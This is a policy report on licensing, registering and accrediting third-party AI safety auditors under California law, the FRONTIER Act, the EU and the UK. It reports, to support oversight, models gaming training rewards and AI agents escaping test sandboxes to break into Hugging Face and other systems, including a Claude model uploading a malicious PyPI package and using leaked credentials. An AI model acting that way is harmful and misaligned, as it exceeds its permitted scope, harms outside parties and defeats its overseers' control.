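# Accreditation and licensing of third-party AI safety auditors, and the effect on developers' own safety checks

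## What AI safety auditors do and what official recognition means

AI safety auditors are outside organisations that examine the models, safety measures and safety claims of companies that train advanced AI systems. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Customers, investors and governments cannot see inside the companies and have little reason to take their word, so developers bring in auditors, much as listed companies bring in accountants. Private auditors have mostly worked under confidential contracts with the developers and without official standing. Governments have now begun to decide who may do the work and whose opinions they will recognise.

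Developers still do most safety checks themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes two stages, both carried out by internal teams. Staff first measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as attack a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. They then test the mitigations, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep people from misusing that capability. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, after which the developer decides whether to release the model, sometimes after a delay.

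Safety checks start long before a model is finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account. Models learn partly by practising tasks and earning rewards for success, and a badly built task can reward cheating. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that it was gaming its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its practice tasks for roughly a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for faults. Staff also check that models stay contained. They run dangerous tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while software monitors for escape attempts, and they later search transcripts of what the model wrote and did.

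*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in developers' checks of their own systems. Staff cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and a company that wants to release a product can put pressure on its safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. An outside auditor has different expertise and no launch date to meet. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and share good practices among them.

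There is some evidence that outside testers find flaws that developers miss. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed. The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time and gave control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. This is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publish it.

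### Evaluation, compliance audit and adequacy assessment

People use "audit" for three different jobs, which an invented example helps distinguish. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a published document on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. One rule is that if a model can break into a defended company network without human help, the developer will not release it until a filter blocks at least 95% of hacking requests.

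An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Here the testers have the model try to break into practice networks and count how often it succeeds. They then send the filter several thousand hacking requests and count how many it blocks. Suppose the model breaks in, and the filter blocks 96 percent of the requests.

In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own rule or a legal one. The auditor reads the test logs, confirms that the tests were done before the release and on the version that customers received, and asks engineers whether the filter was on for everybody. The figure is 96, the rule requires 95, and the records are in order, so the auditor signs an opinion that the developer complied.

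An *adequacy assessment* is a judgement of whether the rule and the safeguards are good enough when the developer follows them. An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. An assessor might well call that inadequate, unless the developer closes an account after its second or third blocked request. So the same filter can pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment without anyone having made an error.

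In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance from adequacy in this way. They also prefer "review" for voluntary checks and keep "audit" mainly for checks against legal duties, a usage that has not caught on. Finding a standard for adequacy is a harder problem. A compliance auditor can check against the developer's own document, but an adequacy assessor needs a standard from elsewhere, and there is little to borrow. Brundage and colleagues found little outside work on whether safeguards suffice against a clearly defined threat, and they found many developers' claims too vague to verify. At the end of 2025, outsiders mostly did evaluations, and in their view full auditing of leading developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist.

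### Registration, designation, accreditation and licence

Recognition means any official status that an authority gives an auditor. It takes four forms, which differ in what the authority vouches for and what auditors without it are not allowed to do.

| Form | What the authority vouches for | What an auditor without it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The auditor supplied the required information | Appear on the official list |
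| Designation | The auditor is acceptable for a purpose named in a law | Produce an audit that counts for that purpose |
| Accreditation | The auditor is competent to do a defined kind of audit | Call itself accredited for that kind of audit |
| Licence | The auditor met the conditions of entry, which may include a test of skill | Do that kind of audit at all |

An auditor can usually work without being registered or accredited, though clients may go elsewhere. Only a licensing requirement, by itself, bars auditors who lack the credential from the market. These forms can also be combined. A legislature can make accreditation a condition of a licence, or it can forbid unregistered auditors to practise, which makes the register a licence with an easy entry test. The name of a credential is therefore a poor guide to its legal effect. For example, several American laws and bills use the term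 "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a private auditor that the state designates or licenses, but the legal effect of that title depends on the text of each law or bill.

Certification applies to the product or company being examined, whereas accreditation applies to the examiner. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An outside certifier examined the company and issued the certificate. In established fields, an accreditation body examines the certifiers and decides whether they are fit to issue such certificates. Official recognition of AI auditors is likewise an assessment of the examiner. A state that licenses an auditor makes no finding about any model, so a developer does not show that its model is safe by hiring a licensed auditor.

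### Who does the work

Four of the best-known private auditors are specialist research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far AI systems can act on their own and has begun to review developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for deception by models. Transluce examines models' internals as well as their answers. SecureBio covers biological risk. Several of these groups set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards.

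Commercial firms are also entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it trains. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine. Homewood and colleagues list accounting, consulting, law and security firms as further candidates for compliance work, and suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluation group. That pairing makes sense because accountants know how to test whether a company followed a procedure, but usually don't know whether a hacking test was any good.

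Government institutes are a third group doing this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US institute, CAISI, is smaller, but had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which in July issued guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing. They would leave the examinations mainly to private bodies and have the state accredit or supervise those bodies, as in financial auditing.

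The field is much smaller than the companies it examines. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has pushed for IVO laws, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred specialised staff in total, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. By comparison, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026.

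Individual engagements are small as well. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team inside OpenAI is six people for four months. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although under the evaluators' own shared standard 20 are often necessary. The staff figures are almost a year old, and money is now coming in. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. That would be about $200 million a year each, well above the British institute's budget. It is unclear whether there are enough qualified people to spend it on.

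### Why recognition reached the agenda in 2026

Researchers had called for outside audits for years, but governments were moved to act by a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other people's computers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reported three break-ins by its Claude models. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

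All four happened during hacking exercises. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic conceded in its later assessment that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. A compliance auditor who confirmed that every planned test had taken place would have missed that gap, because it concerned whether the planned tests were adequate.

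Outside evaluators share some of the blame. An outside evaluation partner had built all four of the faulty exercises. The UK institute reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards to commit to precautions, including checking before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. The incidents strengthened the case for outside auditors, but also showed why the auditors themselves might need checking.

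On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's November programme was narrower than what Altman had promised. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards of independence, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports the letter and the statement, along with two new California laws on auditors and a bill in Congress.

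On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
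2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Eastland observes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord was a real shift for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The shift was limited, however, because the accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Under the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor judges whether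 controls are "operating as intended". This is close to a compliance audit, which a developer could pass even if its controls were intended to do too little. The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

A government that takes up that suggestion must decide what legal form recognition will take, what test auditors must pass to be recognised, who pays them, what they may see, what legal effect an audit has, and who supervises the people who sign it.

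Official recognition may also change how hard developers look for flaws themselves. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. Brundage and colleagues think that a company expecting an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. But a manager could also assume that an officially approved auditor will catch whatever the staff miss, and move some of them to other work. Since developers do most of the checking, even a modest cut in their effort could remove more checking than a few hundred outside auditors can add.

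## Choosing between a register, a designation and a licence

A legislature that wants outsiders to check AI developers must decide whether to require audits and whether to require auditors to hold a credential, and it can do either without the other. California has passed rules on who may audit but does not oblige any developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 but does not license auditors. The main federal bill would impose both requirements on the largest companies, and Britain so far imposes neither.

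### California's compulsory register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a public register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". To register, auditors pay an annual fee and supply information about themselves. Registration is in effect a licence, and an easy one to get, because the digest lists no test of skill.

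The ban applies only to "covered" audits. According to Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms, these are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI followed its own framework is therefore checking compliance with state law, and will presumably have to register. A biologist hired by OpenAI to test whether a model can help someone grow a virus is measuring a capability rather than a control, and may not have to register. The boundary is unclear, because developers promise such tests in their frameworks. The ban could also apply to a firm that has never worked on a frontier model, such as an auditor of hiring software, if state law requires the controls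 it examines.

Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements. Clients could easily mistake the number for a mark of quality, but it mostly shows that the auditor completed the application and paid the fee. The law also requires registered auditors to be independent and to sign their reports, and these duties may matter more than the register itself. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements on certain conditions, because a state board already regulates them. This gives accounting firms a small advantage over specialist evaluators.

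The register could be expensive for its size. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If forty auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year, roughly what it costs to employ another researcher. The real fee should be lower because auditors of every kind of AI will share the cost, but the agency has not yet set one.

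### California's voluntary designation

The second law, SB 813, provides for the agency to designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. This credential is more demanding than registration, but the law expressly allows companies to develop and operate AI without engaging an IVO. A developer's main legal incentive to hire one is a clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm.

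Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework". The two laws still allow a developer to check its own work.

The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill became much narrower as it was amended. At first, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short, and certification would have given developers some protection in court. A later version replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission and the regulatory organisations with IVOs. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version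 in which a covered audit could either check legal compliance or assess against an "advanced safety standard". The commission, the certificates and the advanced standard were all dropped before the final vote.

The surviving provisions recognise expertise in assessing risk, which an adequacy assessor needs, but the only audit they define is a compliance audit. The agency will have to decide which of the two jobs its criteria should test for. It must also decide when to start designating IVOs, because the statute sets a deadline of 1 January 2028 for publishing the criteria but none for designating the first IVO.

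California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought both agency deadlines forward. The criteria and application procedures for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before, and the register is due by 1 December 2027, thirteen months earlier. (Mondaq's briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December for the register, but the order gives only 1 December.) The order did not change the start date of the ban on unregistered audits, 1 January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

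These earlier dates are less binding than the statutory ones. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw it after taking office in January. If the agency misses the earlier dates, the deadlines in the two statutes still apply.

### The November proposal for mandatory licences

The same order asked for advice on stronger rules, including whether every large developer should have IVOs working on its premises. The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November. Four outside experts advised it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026): Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory design at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson,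 a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor of technology governance.

The report proposes nearly the reverse of SB 813. Large developers would have to accept outside assessment at every stage from training to deployment, which the present law leaves optional. Only organisations with a state licence could do the assessments, and the state could revoke that licence. The state would also set baseline standards for all developers, whereas under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the IVOs would turn those standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Beyond auditing, the report proposes emergency shutdown orders and limits on using AI to design AI.

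CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. Discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health fall outside that definition. Some of the report's contributors argue that auditors who gain a credential for catastrophic risk will find it easier to examine other harms later. This is plausible for procedural work but less so for technical work, since a specialist in hacking tests has no particular skill in measuring bias.

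None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the politics look favourable. Jefferson Public Radio cites a spring survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. Timing is a harder problem. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs two thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but securing the votes could mean dropping the bill's strongest provisions. A bill in a special session needs only simple majorities, but it would take effect about three months after the session closed.

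If the legislature takes the ordinary route, the agency would publish its criteria for voluntary designation in May 2027, open the register in December, begin mandatory licensing in January 2028, and start enforcing the register a year later. It would then be running three credentials for what may be the same few dozen organisations. A licensing bill would be better if it merged them, perhaps by letting one application count for all three.

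### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. The House has not made it law by itself, of course, and the published text, dated 22 July, is the version as introduced. It covers foundation models, which are broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks, if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It then divides the larger developers of such models by money, measured over the preceding three years and including affiliated companies:

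- a *large frontier developer* has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. The bill would not require this auditor to have a licence, only demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also cover models the company uses only internally.

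The bill therefore requires a licence for the adequacy assessment but not for the compliance audit. This split makes sense because a second auditor can repeat a compliance check, while an adequacy assessment rests on judgement, so it depends more on who does it.

The federal bill's "license" is in effect a designation, because it determines whose assessment satisfies the legal duty. The bill would bar unlicensed organisations from acting as IVOs, but a developer could still hire an unlicensed group for any other testing. Unlike California's "registration", the federal "license" mostly does not shut people out of a line of work. A small evaluator could also take part in the mandatory assessments without becoming an IVO, because a licensed organisation may subcontract part of the work to specialists, who then take on the same obligations. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence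 and bring in a group that knows how to test a model for hacking skills.

If the President signed the bill on 1 July 2027, large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to retain a compliance auditor. The Commerce Department would have 180 days, until 28 December 2027, to write the licensing rules. The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the department first licenses one that has room for a client. If the first such licence came six months after the rules, the largest developers would have until about the end of June 2029. This delay means companies don't have to retain an IVO before a licensed one is available. But the bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an official could postpone the whole upper tier indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as not good enough.

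The thresholds have a similar weakness. The department may raise those for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, that model could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill would also override state rules, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules. How much of California's scheme would survive depends on how courts interpret the override. An override is unlikely for now. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that overriding state AI laws is "basically off the table" before then, and expects the votes to be hard to find in the next Congress.

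### Other American states

Illinois's annual audit, required from 2028, is the clearest alternative to California's approach. Audits can begin without an agency first having to write criteria and process applications. But developers have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent, and a developer that wants an easy audit can more easily find one.

Legislators in New York, Ohio and Minnesota have also proposed bills. All three states elected new legislatures in November, so bills from the old sessions that have not passed must start again in 2027. Virginia has an act on the subject, but the enacted text only orders a study and does not create a scheme for recognising AI auditors.

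### Britain and the European Union

Britain starts from accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, assesses certifiers and laboratories in many industries against international standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025 and sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has orderly procedures for managing AI, but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

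For AI auditors more generally, the British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) begins with a code of ethics for the profession and a description of the skills practitioners need, and leaves the accreditation of firms for later. This order makes sense because an accreditor needs a standard to examine firms against, and there is still no settled one for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough. The route is voluntary, and no British law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

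The European Union has two separate systems. Its AI Act uses *notified bodies*, private or public organisations that a member state designates to examine products before sale. They deal with certain high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside examination. Most other high-risk systems need only the provider's own assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

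Notified bodies have no role in checking general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The Act requires developers of the most capable of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its signatories commit to using qualified independent external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process, or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. No authority keeps a list of qualified evaluators. The developer decides who qualifies under the code's criteria, and the Commission can question that decision.

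| Scheme | Who must undergo an audit | Who may do it | From when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only, for covered audits | Register due 1 December 2027; ban on others from 1 January 2029 | Law |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Any auditor; IVO designation is optional | Criteria due 1 May 2027 | Law |
| California, November report | Large frontier developers | Licensed IVOs | No date; January 2028 if an ordinary law passes in 2027 | Recommendation |
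| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Large frontier developers, yearly | Any competent, independent third party | One year after enactment | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Very large frontier developers, with reports at least every six months | Licensed IVOs | One year after the first available IVO gets a licence | Bill |
| EU, notified bodies | Providers of some high-risk systems | Bodies that a member state has designated | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Law |
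| EU, external evaluators | Signatories of the code, with exceptions | Evaluators who meet the code's criteria | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| UK, accreditation | Nobody | Any auditor; accreditation is optional | No date | Voluntary |

### Fitting the form to the supply of auditors

A strict licence protects clients from incompetent auditors, but it also reduces the number of auditors, and this field starts with very few. By rough arithmetic, the number needed depends heavily on the choice of scope. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI. If seven companies counted as very large developers and each needed a team of that size all year, the work would occupy 42 people, which a field with a few hundred specialists could manage. If a proper adequacy assessment took thirty people per company, it would occupy 210, most of the field, and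 the same specialists also do the evaluations that developers commission voluntarily.

There is a good case for a narrow licence that covers only adequacy assessments of the few largest developers, along the lines of the FRONTIER Act. Compliance audits can draw on a much larger pool of accountants, lawyers and security firms, for whom a register with duties of independence is probably enough. Voluntary designation is useful mainly because it lets an agency test its criteria while mistakes do little harm, since an auditor that it wrongly rejects can go on working. Auditors may not apply, though, because an organisation that already has more work than it can handle gains little from an optional title unless clients or courts start to care about it.

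California's sequence of designation first and a mandatory licence later is therefore reasonable in principle. But if legislators act quickly on the November report, the agency will have only months to learn from the voluntary stage.

### Private regulators or government testers

Most of these schemes leave the examining to private organisations. The fullest argument for doing so is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, one of the advisers on California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough, while companies that regulate themselves have the knowledge but answer to nobody. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants, license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and require each developer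 to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Developers could choose their regulator and switch to another. The regulators would compete to achieve the required outcome at the lowest cost, and the government would monitor the results and revoke the licences of those that fail.

With driverless cars, for example, a state could set a maximum rate of injury crashes per million miles and let licensed regulators decide how to achieve it. One might rely on simulations, another on inspecting software, and a third on sensors in the cars. After a year or two, the state could tell from the crash figures whose clients were safe.

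An auditor checks a company against a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas a regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market writes the detailed requirements itself. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to their proposal. It states that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each applicant for a licence can propose its own benchmarks and methods for reaching that outcome. California's November report keeps more of the rule-writing with the state and leaves the IVOs to devise the tests.

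The non-profit Fathom promotes a voluntary version, which the early text of SB 813 broadly describes. The state approves private bodies, and developers can choose to be assessed by them in return for better protection in court. Such a scheme is easier to pass because no company has to join. Developers with careful safety practices can earn the protection with little extra effort. But the scheme has less influence over the companies that most need watching, because a reckless developer can decide that the protection is not worth the scrutiny.

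The main difficulty for both versions is that a government cannot easily observe the outcome it cares about, because catastrophes, unlike crashes, are hopefully too rare to count. Suppose two private regulators each oversee one developer, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 under the good regulator and 1 in 100 under the bad one. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record (0.999¹⁰) and the bad one has a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰), so a decade of results would barely help the government tell them apart. Meanwhile, developers would have a strong incentive to prefer whichever regulator was cheaper and less demanding.

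Supporters' partial answer is that the government can count more frequent warning signs, such as the escapes and break-ins of 2026. But Anthropic found its first three such incidents only by searching its own records, and a regulator whose clients searched less would score better. So the government would have to judge private regulators by their methods as well as their results. It would need its own technical experts to do this, and the market was supposed to remove that need.

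That weakens the case for private regulators but doesn't settle it in favour of government testing. Public testers have no client to please, can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and can compare every developer. CAISI found flaws that OpenAI had missed, which shows that a government team can do first-rate work. The usual objection to public testing is staffing, because the same experts can earn far more at a developer. A public institute's budget and priorities can also change with an election. A private auditor can pay more and can hold licences from several governments at once, so developers wouldn't have to repeat the same examination in each country.

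Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf. An American scheme could borrow this arrangement, with licensed private bodies doing the regular assessments and CAISI repeating a few of them each year. Judging whether "every element" of an applicant's plan is adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would require, takes people who could also run such tests, so Congress would have to pay for that expertise whether it chose private or government examiners.

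## Testing an auditor's competence before recognising it

Under any form of recognition, a government has to decide how applicants must prove their competence. It can review documents on an applicant's methods and staff, or give the applicant a system with known flaws and count how many the applicant finds. None of the American laws and bills requires such a test. They rely on paperwork or leave the decision to the developer that hires the auditor.

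### What American laws and bills ask for

Illinois requires the least of auditors. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety. Experience of employing or contracting with specialists counts towards that expertise, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so an accounting firm could presumably cite a consultant it hired for an earlier job. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause for its compliance audits.

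James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, register or board to back up this clause. They co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a more formal profession, but they are right that nobody decides who may work as an auditor. The developer has to choose, and "generally accepted auditing standards" are of little help. Such standards cover how to plan an audit, take samples and keep evidence, but not what makes a good hacking test. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI systems.

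California's register requires more documents but hardly any more proof of competence. Under the text of AB 1405 reproduced by CalMatters, an auditor must file its name and contact details, the California laws under which it does audits, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. Only the procedure reveals much about the auditor's skill. It must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor that makes no such claim does not have to justify its protocols. The agency will publish the file next to a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

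Once auditors register, AB 1405 requires the people on each audit to have, between them, the knowledge and skills it needs, including any specialist expertise. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could demand more of auditors without a new law. Licensed accountants satisfy all these duties if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards include a general duty of competence, but in practice accountants judge for themselves whether they know enough about AI models.

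The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the most demanding application. An organisation that wants a licence as an IVO would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and other methods it would use to judge whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate;
- its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer takes it;
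- its way of keeping those methods up to date as models and companies change;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors who would do the assessments.

Officials could learn a lot from such a plan. For hacking risk, a good plan would describe the practice networks, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts. It would also explain who replaces a test once every new model passes it. The bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licences, so biologists could judge the methods for assessing biological risk.

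But a plan only shows what an applicant intends to do, and a weak organisation can hire somebody to write a strong one. The approval standard is also odd in requiring the official in charge to find every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models assessed reach an acceptable level of risk. No auditor can ensure that, because the developer decides whether to make the fixes the auditor recommends. Officials will have to read the phrase loosely to license anyone. Once an IVO is licensed, its lead assessor would certify in each report that the organisation was qualified to do the assessment, which is useful but still a self-declaration.

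A dropped version of SB 813 could give the California agency a better starting point. According to the California State Assembly analysis, its criteria for IVOs would have included whether an organisation could identify foreseeable risks, verify that a system would stay at an appropriate level of risk, and tell when the system needed continued monitoring. These criteria concern abilities rather than documents, but that version did not say how to test those abilities, and the agency has until May 2027 to work that out.

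### Competent for what depth of audit?

An organisation may be competent to examine one model for three weeks but unable to tell whether the company is hiding another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion. A higher level requires more evidence and relies less on trust.

| Level | Usual length | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
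|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; company documents and statements; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
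| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; detailed records of computing power | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

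A hypothetical developer's filter must block 95 percent of hacking requests. An AAL-1 auditor sends requests to the filter, counts how many it blocks, and accepts the company's word that every customer has the same filter. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. If the company switched the filter off for a large client in March, an AAL-3 auditor would see that. An AAL-4 auditor should also detect a copy of the model running without any filter, even if the company had tried to hide it.

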